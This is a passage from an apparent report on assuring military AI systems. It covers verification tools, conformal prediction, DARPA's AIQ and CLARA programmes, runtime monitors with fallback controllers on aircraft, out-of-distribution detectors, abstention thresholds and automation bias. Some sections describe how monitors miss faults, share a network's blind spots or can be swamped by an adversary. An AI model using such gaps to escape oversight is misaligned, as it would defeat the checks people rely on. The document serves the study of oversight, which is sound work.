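| Large images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The list can include networks whose problems no tool has solved, and the largest network came with only 18 problems. Even that network has only about a fiftieth as many parameters as a small language model with seven billion. The sentence classifier, the network in the table most like a language model, is more than a million times smaller than such a model. Formal verification therefore suits a compact drone controller much better than a general-purpose model.

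Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition gave ten points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one, so one incorrect answer cancelled fifteen correct ones. Some tools give verdicts that fall short of proof. SobolBox infers its "property holds" verdicts from samples, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. A buyer who hears that a supplier has "verified" a network should ask which tool gave the verdict and what the verdict means.

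Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical tolerances, so one tool could in principle get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it met the original specification exactly when they ran the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on how a computer runs the network. A drone's processor could round differently from the verifier's, so a sensible requirement leaves a margin for the difference.

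### Properties that nobody can write down

The collision-avoidance proofs are possible because "straight ahead" and "approaching" can be defined as ranges of angles and speeds. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this image shows a tank". It would have to be a formula over pixel values that is true for exactly those images that show a tank, from any angle, in any light and under any camouflage net. Such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

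For image networks, engineers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They prove that the network's label for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, perhaps 1% of the brightness range. The proof covers far more variations than any trial could, and it rules out attacks on that image that stay within the limit. But all of those variations look like the original to a person. A camouflage net or a new viewing angle changes many pixels by much more than 1%, so the proof does not cover it. If the launcher detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher, the proof shows only that it will also mislabel nearly identical images.

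One set of problems in the competition partly works around the missing definition by using a generator, a network that produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. The generator's inputs are that distance and a few numbers that vary the surroundings, so an engineer can define a region over these inputs instead of over pixels. A proof then covers every image that the generator can produce from inputs in that region, a much richer set than slight changes to one photograph. However, it doesn't cover every real image, and it leaves out any kind of scene that the generator never produces.

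### Conformal prediction

Without a definition of the right answer, statisticians can still use labelled examples to promise how often a system's output will include it. Conformal prediction does this by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The procedure for the launcher detector might go as follows:

1. Testers collect 999 labelled images that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each image, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the detector gives to the correct label. A high score means that the detector did badly.
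3. They sort the scores. For a 90% target they take number (999 + 1) × 0.9, the 900th smallest, as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new image, the system lists every label with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a confidence of at least 15%.

If the detector gives a new image 55% for "launcher", 30% for "fuel truck" and 10% for "crane", the set contains "launcher" and "fuel truck". An analyst can see at once that the system has not narrowed the answer to one label.

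The promise rests on an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the correct label. The confidence scores don't need to be accurate for this to hold, but a detector that is often confidently wrong will get a threshold close to 1, and its sets will be too long to be useful. The true rate for a given threshold also depends on which 999 images were drawn, and will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

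The 90% is an average and, like average accuracy, it can hide poor performance in some conditions. If the sets include the right label for 95% of desert images and 45% of snow images, a mix with 10% snow gives 90%. In a winter campaign with 60% snow, the rate falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 45 = 65%. The average can also hide failures on rare targets. If launchers are rare, a system that never listed "launcher" could still include the right label for nearly every vehicle.

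Testers can set a separate threshold for launchers, or for snow, but each threshold needs its own calibration images. Stricter targets also need more images. With 999 images, the strictest target the method can support is 99.9%, and the threshold is then the highest score. A target of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 images.

Conformal prediction needs only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works on networks too large for exact proof. Two tools in the verification competition, NNV and n2v, use it for this reason. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV can give only probabilistic guarantees when it uses this method.

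### AIQ: predicting what a general-purpose model can do

Both methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the models are too large for exact verification and nobody can collect calibration cases for every use people will find for them. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme is looking for guarantees that would cover such models. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares the task with designing bridges and jets, for which engineers can rely on mathematical theory. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, current evaluations give models the kind of quiz that people take, with no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions.

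DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes a programme to test the hypothesis that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, will allow guaranteed quantification of what AI can do. It divides the work into three levels. For specific problems, researchers use a model's results on some test items to predict its results on others. For classes of problems, they predict performance across a family of tasks and on combinations of skills. For natural classes, they work backwards from a class of problems to the kind of model that will handle it best. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

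For specific problems, a predicted score must come within 5% of the measured score. If a model scores 80% on questions about supply orders, any prediction from 76% to 84% would pass. Predictions this accurate would help a buyer who can't test every model on every task, but they would not show which orders the model gets wrong or how much harm the worst mistake could do.

AIQ has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop the mathematics, and teams in the second test it on full-sized models. DARPA does not let any organisation work in both, so none tests its own theory. The programme has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of model design. DARPA told bidders to budget from January 2025, but the programme manager, Patrick Shafto, was reviewing "one year" of progress in July 2026. This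 suggests that work began in mid-2025 and that the first phase will probably end around the start of 2027.

The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract in the second area to build the evaluation toolkit, MAGNET. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) explains that MAGNET will compare each theory's predictions with results from current models and generate difficult problems outside the usual range. MAGNET also uses evaluation cards, which record what a developer claims about a system and under which constraints. These cards could stop a supplier from quietly extending a result to conditions that nobody tested.

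Published research so far has done more to measure the problem than to solve it. In the AIQ-funded study *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions on facts and mathematics, then used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and confirmed that 92% to 98% had the same meaning. Across 13 models, rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across all the wordings.

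The two findings are compatible because newly wrong and newly right answers largely cancel out in an average. The newest models Faghih and colleagues tested date from spring 2025, so current models may be steadier. Asking a question in several wordings and taking the majority answer recovered some of the lost accuracy but required more computing.

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) comes closer to AIQ's goal. It estimates a new model's benchmark score from that model's answers to a few questions and the stored answers of about 95 earlier models. The method turns the answers into lists of numbers, places models that answer alike close together on an eight-dimensional map, and fits a formula that relates a model's position to its score. On a medical exam of 1,000 questions, its estimates from 16 answers were off by 6.6 percentage points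 on average, compared with 8.7 points when the score was estimated just by marking those 16 answers. On mathematics, simple marking was better once there were 64 answers, with an error of 3.9 points against 7.0 for the method.

They also prove a bound for a simpler version, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour on the map:

difference in scores ≤ γ(2c + δ)

Here δ is the distance between the two models on the map, c is the largest error in any model's position, and γ limits how quickly scores can change with distance. With γ = 2, c = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.04, or four percentage points. The bound holds with high probability, provided such a γ exists. It is tight only if one of the earlier models is close to the new one on the map. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may fail for a model that is much better than all its predecessors.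 This limitation matters for the Pentagon, whose strategy is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release.

Shafto reviewed the programme's first year in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote in Seoul in July 2026. He described evaluation as almost exclusively empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Guaranteed performance was evidently still a goal, since he spoke of promising routes toward it. The ICML workshop that hosted him, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), shared this goal and called for guarantees, in advance, about when performance will carry over to larger models, changed conditions and combined tasks.

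Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that Shafto also presented recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean can catch a faulty derivation but can't show that a real model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the mathematics will still depend on tests like MAGNET's.

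### Combining learning with rules that people can read

AIQ tries to predict what a finished model will do. DARPA has also funded a different approach, in which engineers build the system so that people can inspect the reasoning behind each answer. These systems, often called neuro-symbolic, combine the written rules of early AI with statistical learning. They use a neural network for perception and logic for at least some of their conclusions.

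DARPA announced one such programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), in 2022. Its planned demonstration was a surveillance mission in which an autonomous system would build a picture of a crowded, changing city. This is demanding because a city contains many objects and situations that no rule-writer has listed. ANSR's teams appear to have published mostly papers on individual methods, which give a buyer little evidence of how a complete system would perform in the field.

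A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, opened for proposals in February 2026. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (DARPA, 2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted logical building blocks. This is narrower than the usual meaning of assurance, because a proof that anyone can follow may still start from a false observation.

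DARPA's *CLARA* objects to the industry's habit of tacking reasoning components onto a large language model, saying this typically gives weak assurance. In such designs, the model usually sends requests to a separate reasoning program. The objection is reasonable because the program can prove only that its reply follows from the request. The proof does not cover whether the model translated the problem correctly or used the reply properly.

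CLARA aims to build logic into the learned part, during both training and use. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, cites an existing system, DeepProbLog, as an example. In its standard demonstration, a network estimates the digits in two handwritten images, and a written rule adds them. The training examples give only the total. If the total is 3, the system uses the rule to find the pairs that could produce it (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0) and adds up their probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to raise that combined probability. The network learns to read digits that nobody labelled, and a person can read and correct the rule.

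Reasoning of this kind can become impossibly slow. A full table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ entries are enough, or about 61,000. Grosof, the programme's manager, presents such structure as a way to keep computing time manageable. The saving depends on the groups being independent, which they would not be if a snowstorm degraded every sensor at once.

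In CLARA's first phase, which lasts 15 months, each team must combine at least one kind of learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning. The system's answers must be fully verifiable, and its error rate must be no higher than the best existing system's. The second phase lasts nine months, adds another kind of learning and requires that training, too, run in a manageable time. CLARA is basic research, with at most $2 million for each team, and bidders were to assume a start in June 2026. Language models are in scope as a kind of neural network. Suggested uses include medicine, supply chains and the "kill web", the network that links sensors to weapons.

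Part of Grosof's evidence that readable rules can work is a 2015 pilot on compliance with a US banking regulation. His rule-based system was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, mostly manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. But a battlefield, unlike a regulation, doesn't consist of written rules. His military example is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Suppose the rule forbids a strike if the probability of a bus nearby is above 1%, and the detector gives 0.1% for a bus covered in snow. The system can then produce a valid proof that the strike is permitted, even though the bus is there.

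One prospective bidder raised a similar point, asking how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may be within an attack target. DARPA replied that CLARA focuses on conclusions that carry probabilities and information about their uncertainty. A commander shown a range such as 0.1% to 30% would at least know that the estimate is very uncertain. But someone has to calibrate that range, and logic can apply a threshold but can't set it, because that is a legal and moral decision.

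### The case for general-purpose models

An armed force that can't spare experts to check an AI system's reasoning may prefer a weaker system whose reasoning a computer can check. Critics of programmes like ANSR and CLARA often object that general-purpose models now outperform many hybrids, so engineers who add hand-built logic are putting effort into a weaker system. Competition mathematics supports the critics on performance. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems built around formal proof and a symbolic geometry engine, and a computer could check each step of their proofs. A year later its general-purpose Gemini model reached gold while working in ordinary language, but its proofs needed expert markers.

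In DARPA's own AI Cyber Challenge, language models did well with separate programs testing their output, which also weakens the agency's objection to tacked-on tools. An external check can be enough when the final product is something a computer can run.

General-purpose models may also supply the logic. Ladner and colleagues report that developers used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to create vibecheck in two months. The tool came second of 13 in the 2026 verification competition. People can inspect the resulting program, and the competition's penalty for false proofs gives them a reason to. Logic therefore seems most worth using where people have to know why a system reached an answer and can't test the answer directly, as with a rule of engagement. CLARA's limit on error rates at least means that a hybrid can't pass if it is easy to explain but wrong more often.

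### Why every guarantee needs a premise

If an enemy replaces all its launchers with inflatable copies that look identical to the camera, a detector that correctly labelled the launchers must mislabel the copies, because it receives the same pixels. Neither a proof about the network nor any amount of data from before the switch could prevent this error.

The general argument is that no method can provide a guarantee that concerns the world and not just the program's calculations, survives any change of conditions, and rests only on evidence from before the system entered service, because some change of conditions will always make that evidence irrelevant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a formal theory of general intelligence to reach a related conclusion, that safety guarantees are "necessarily distribution-relative". Each guarantee holds only for a stated mix of tasks and conditions.

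Each method in this field works by relaxing one or more of the demands. Formal verification gives up the first, since it proves what a network computes and not whether the answer is true. It also covers only inputs within a region. Conformal prediction keeps the first but relaxes the second, because field cases must resemble the calibration cases. The bound that Helm and colleagues prove for AIQ also relaxes the second, by assuming that models with similar answers have similar scores. CLARA relaxes the first, because it proves that a conclusion follows from rules and observations but does not prove the observations. Monitoring a system in operation relaxes the third by bringing in new evidence.

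These premises differ in how well they hold against an enemy. A formal proof covers the worst input in its region, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing inputs within that region. Conformal prediction lacks this protection because its guaranteed rate depends on the mix of cases, which an opponent can change by favouring hard ones.

They also differ in how quickly anyone would notice a failure. A few lines of code can check many times a second whether speed and distance are still inside the region that a proof covers. A drop in the conformal rate from 90% to 65% shows up only as about seven misses in 20 confirmed results instead of two, and for a missile launcher, confirmation may not come until after the strike.

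## Limiting harm while the system is running

In runtime assurance, a software monitor checks a system many times a second during operation and switches control to a simpler, trusted fallback before the system crosses a limit. Engineers have to prove that the monitor will switch soon enough and that the fallback will keep the vehicle safe, but they do not have to prove that the main controller is safe or even understand how it works.

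The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human failure. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The system contains no machine learning, but the same arrangement works if a neural network is flying instead of a pilot, because the monitor uses only the aircraft's position and trajectory.

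### How the handover works

A basic design runs through these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the aircraft's position and motion, and calculates whether the fallback could still keep it within its limits if it took over a moment later.
3. If so, the proposed command goes through unchanged.
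4. If not, the fallback takes over and flies a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
5. A return rule decides when the primary controller gets control back.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

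Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s towards an altitude floor. The monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and the recovery manoeuvre then slows the descent by 30 m/s every second, which is about three times the acceleration of gravity. With v as the speed, t as the delay and a as the deceleration, the height lost is

vt + v²/(2a) = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 30) ≈ 50 + 167 = 217 metres.

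The switch must therefore happen at least 217 metres above the floor, or 237 metres if the altitude reading could be 20 metres too high. Without the sensor error, the required height rises from 67 metres at 50 m/s to 767 metres at 200 m/s, so one fixed switching height would be too low for fast descents or far too high for slow ones.

The calculation also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If battle damage or a heavy load reduced the deceleration to 20 m/s², recovery would take 300 metres. An aircraft that switched at 217 metres would pass through the floor still descending at 58 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

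### The cost of caution

Adding a large margin for all these uncertainties can make the monitor switch too early for the aircraft to complete its mission. Suppose the aircraft must descend to 250 metres above the floor to photograph a target. A monitor that switches at 237 metres allows this. One that switches at 300 metres prevents crashes but also ends every run before the camera is in range.

The Auto GCAS designers used a 1995 study to measure how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying pilots. The pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example above, 1.5 seconds is 150 metres of descent, so the acceptable range is 217 to 367 metres, before allowing for sensor error. One pilot said that a single unnecessary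 recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The requirements therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off switch. When a monitor oversees a neural network instead of a pilot, a commander can still switch it off if it keeps causing missions to fail.

A monitor can reduce this drawback by simulating the recovery in flight instead of relying on a safe region calculated beforehand. Conditions calculated in advance need little computing power, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they become conservative when the mathematical certificates behind them are restrictive. Simulation can allow the aircraft more room, though its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

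The return rule involves a similar choice. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may dive again immediately, and control will switch back and forth, which can wear out the aircraft's actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to blend the two commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of this approach on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. The system gave the fallback more weight as the aircraft approached a limit, and returned full control to the pilot as it moved away. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits, but briefly exceeded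 the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The software had capped the commanded g-force, but the aircraft's response to commands was more complex than the simple lag in the model.

An overshoot that small does no harm if designers set the limit well below what the pilot and airframe can bear. The pilot's commands in these tests were intentionally unsafe, and the method does not depend on who or what issues the commands, so the tests are relevant to AI even though no AI flew in them.

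### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme applied runtime assurance to vehicles with learned components and combined it with tools for finding faults during design. One of these tools, VerifAI, generates test scenarios and searches for those in which a system fails. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) used VerifAI and a flight simulator to test an experimental Boeing system, in which a neural network tracked the runway's centre line. Retraining the network on the findings removed several of the failure cases. Retraining can only address failures that the search finds, so the aircraft still needed monitors.

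*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the monitors that Collins Aerospace built for the taxiing aircraft. Three of them estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the neural network, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and measurements of acceleration. The software used whichever estimate had the highest confidence at the time. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data.

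The system could order the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. At half speed, an aircraft with the same brakes needs a quarter of the distance to stop, so slowing down gave the network time to recover before the system had to order a halt, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. To simulate a fault, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

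The programme also tested a small real aircraft on the ground. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When testers degraded or covered the camera feed, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Another team installed a tracker on Boeing's autonomous Cessna Caravan. *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms* (2021) reports that the tracker followed an aircraft down a runway, although its developers had removed all aircraft from the training images. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of unfamiliar object in a familiar setting.

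*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration, of collision avoidance rather than taxiing, in which a neural network planned a route around another aircraft while a conventional planner prepared an alternative. The assurance software predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Separately, formal verification of Boeing's collision-avoidance network found that in one situation it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which its designers had not intended. If nobody finds this kind of fault beforehand, a monitor has to catch it in flight.

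These demonstrations are good evidence that monitors can contain a faulty network, but engineers had planted most of the faults. A handful of tests can't show how often the monitors would miss an unexpected fault. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said after the first phase that the tools needed to cover hazards better and be more robust to changing surroundings before anyone could deploy them.

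Cofer raised a more basic doubt in 2020 about whether engineers can build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for steering along a taxiway, because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position, so the monitor doesn't have to interpret an image. A monitor for obstacle recognition, however, needs some perception of its own. In 2023, Cofer still expected complex vision functions to be a challenge wherever aviation requires the highest levels of assurance.

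Runtime assurance is still attractive because engineers don't have to re-verify the monitor each time they change the network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural-network controllers directly.

### From simulated dogfights to real F-16s

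DARPA's air combat work also put a strong but unproven controller inside limits, though it began without most of them. In the simulated AlphaDogfight contest of August 2020, an AI agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the AI pilots had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The winning agent was especially good at head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The simulator also gave it the opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and sensors.

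The contest therefore showed that an AI agent could outmanoeuvre a good pilot when it had perfect information and collisions had no consequences. It gave no evidence that the agent could win while obeying the rules, or that it would behave safely in a real aircraft.

The next stage, under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, put AI agents in control of the X-62A. The agents had taught themselves through billions of simulated manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Before the flights, engineers added rules against overloading the airframe and moved to live flying only when simulations showed it was routinely safe. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. It started with defensive flying and built up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet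 of each other.

Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They could disengage the AI independently, and Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. In a video described by Breaking Defense, DARPA claims that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials kept the results of the dogfights secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents still won once they had to obey the rules.

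Defense News counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and made more than 100,000 lines of software changes during the tests. Even if the AI had stayed the same and the flights had been independent, 21 flights without a takeover would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a takeover rate above about 13% per flight. The absence of takeovers is better evidence for the whole arrangement of simulation, safety rules, gradual build-up and watchful pilots than for any one version of the AI. This roughly matches the programme's purpose, which its manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said was to demonstrate that such agents could be tested safely.

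In July 2023 the Air Force also flew an XQ-58A, a jet-powered drone, with machine-learning agents in control. The drone had no safety pilot on board, so preparation mattered more. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that the test squadron first carried out a systems-theoretic process analysis. This method starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them, including correct commands given too early or too late. Engineers can use it to identify which limits a monitor should enforce, but not to estimate how often the network will approach them.

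Even a perfect record on the X-62A would cover only part of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is meant to address some of these gaps by covering fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, where agents have incomplete information and conditions may drift from those in training.

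On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Unlike the one-of-a-kind X-62A, the jet was a standard one from the fleet. Engineers had added a kit that can operate its flight controls and sensors, without changing its core software. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control. Several F-16s have been converted, and the AIR programme will use them to test multiple agents in flight.

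The announcement is evidence that the Air Force can now test combat AI on more than one aircraft, which should allow far more flights than the X-62A could. It includes no combat results or failure rates. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, then the programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in war. Moving beyond visual range also makes runtime assurance less complete. A monitor can still enforce a minimum altitude or a safe distance between friendly jets, but it can't determine whether a distant radar contact is an enemy fighter or an airliner.

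### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When the danger is a wrong judgement rather than a dangerous position, engineers can monitor the model itself. One common method uses the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before it chooses a label. Images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The monitor compares each new list with those from the training images and flags the new image if even the nearest ones are too far away. This checks for unfamiliar inputs, which an ordinary confidence score does not do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such methods and sets out caveats for engineers who build them into safety-critical systems.

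Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images that reach the missile-launcher detector are unlike its training data. The monitor flags 90% of these, but also 5% of the familiar images. It therefore raises 585 flags, only 90 of them for unfamiliar images, and misses ten unfamiliar images. A stricter setting would catch some of those ten, but would also send many more familiar images to an analyst. The 90% is an estimate based on the unfamiliar images that the testers thought to collect, and the monitor may do much worse on a kind that they didn't imagine.

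A deeper limitation of these monitors is that unfamiliar images are not always the ones the detector gets wrong. An inflatable launcher can look familiar enough to raise no flag, even though the detector is wrong about it. A harmless change, such as a new camera with a slight colour tint, may trigger a flag on every image even if the detector still works well. The monitor may also share the detector's blind spot. If the network relies on concrete pads as a shortcut for identifying launchers, a fuel truck on a pad produces nearly the same list of numbers as a launcher on one.

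### Choosing not to answer

If a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it can abstain and pass the case to a person or another sensor. The simplest such system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The table gives invented results for 1,000 images.

| Answers only if confidence is at least | Images answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Images passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
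| No threshold | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0 |
| 60% | 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 100 |
| 80% | 750 | 35 | 4.7% | 250 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

Each increase in the threshold requires analysts to check more images for every error they find. The first 100 images passed to them contain 60 of the detector's errors, but raising the threshold from 80% to 95% passes on another 250 images to remove only 25 errors, or ten images per error. At two minutes an image, the strictest setting gives analysts nearly 17 hours of work for every 1,000 images the detector processes. A unit with one analyst and a few hours would have to accept more errors or leave images unchecked.

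The table also assumes that the detector's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of netting, and the detector answers on 100 more images with at least 95% confidence but gets 80 of them wrong. It now makes 90 errors in 600 answers at the 95% threshold, and its error rate rises from 2% to 15%. The Air Force's target-recognition program had misplaced confidence of 90%, so any threshold below that would have let its errors through. Adding a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would help if it detected the change. But an opponent could exploit the monitor by painting ordinary trucks strangely, so that the system abstains on them and leaves analysts with more images than they can review.

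DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, announced in 2019, sought systems that could assess their own competence and describe it in terms people understand, including the conditions in which they do a task well or badly. This was a broader aim than abstaining on single cases. Before a mission, a drone might report that it finds 95% of vehicles on open roads by day but has little data on fog. A commander could then send a different drone or wait for the fog to clear, instead of discovering the weakness mid-mission.

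Such a report relies on the system's record, so it can describe only differences that the record captures. If nobody noted whether the launchers in past images stood on concrete or under trees, the drone can't warn that it fails under trees. The drone also has to identify its current conditions, and if it got them wrong, it would report the wrong success rate for the mission. Testers would therefore need to compare these self-assessments with actual results, just as they check confidence scores.

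### Where a safe fallback exists

Runtime assurance works best when a simple sensor can measure the quantity being limited, a fallback can keep the vehicle safe, and there is enough time to switch. It is well suited to limits on altitude, airspeed, distance from a runway's centre line and separation between friendly aircraft. Commanders still have to ask whether the fallback is safe in war. A ground vehicle can usually stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, but a truck that stops under artillery fire or a drone that circles near an air-defence battery may be in more danger.

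Target identification has no measurable limit for a monitor to check. No instrument can measure whether a vehicle is an ambulance the way an altimeter measures height, and a monitor that could reliably tell an ambulance from a launcher would be a better detector than the one it was monitoring. Abstention can help in a planned strike because holding fire is often an acceptable fallback. An air-defence crew facing a possible incoming missile has no such fallback, because holding fire may let a real missile through and firing may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, as a US Patriot battery did in 2003.

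Plans have a similar problem. A program can check a plan against set limits and reject one that leaves a tanker without fuel, but those checks won't catch a mistaken belief about where the enemy will attack. Rejecting a plan may also leave the staff without a replacement, and doing nothing can also cause casualties. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) suggests that a system whose uncertainty is too high should fall back on fixed logic, run in a reduced mode or return control to a human operator. For identification and planning, often only the operator can make the judgement, so the operator needs the time and information to do so.

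When engineers can't verify a system's judgement, they can still block a weapon from firing outside a set area, after a set time or more than a set number of times. If the detector mistakes a bus for a launcher inside the permitted area, these limits won't prevent the strike, but they can stop the system from repeating the mistake across a city.

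## Setting the operator's role and the time for review

Armed forces often guard against machine error by having a person approve each recommendation. This works only if that person can tell bad recommendations from good ones, which is hard when nearly all of them are good.

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance in the current conditions justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less than that. Suppose the launcher detector makes 1,000 identifications and 990 are right. An operator who accepts everything lets all ten errors through, so the review adds delay but no safety. An operator who rejects 40% of the identifications at random discards 396 correct ones and still passes six of the errors.

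Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, even when there is evidence that it is better than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

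### Why success weakens the check

If one recommendation in 1,000 contains a severe error, an operator who reviews 50 a day will meet one about every 20 working days. In between, checking finds nothing seriously wrong, so the operator gradually learns to check less, which is understandable given the machine's good record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people make significantly more errors from checking too little when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

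A more accurate machine can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. If a machine is wrong at a rate e and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, a share e(1 − c) of all its recommendations are uncaught errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and an alert reviewer catches 95% of the errors, that share is 0.5%. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and a complacent reviewer catches 30% of the errors, it is 0.7%.

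In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) cites John Zerilli and colleagues for the stronger claim that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Whether this is true depends on how far the reviewer's attention falls. In the example above, the better machine gives the better result as long as the reviewer still catches more than half of its errors. Pfaff adds that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to correct it.

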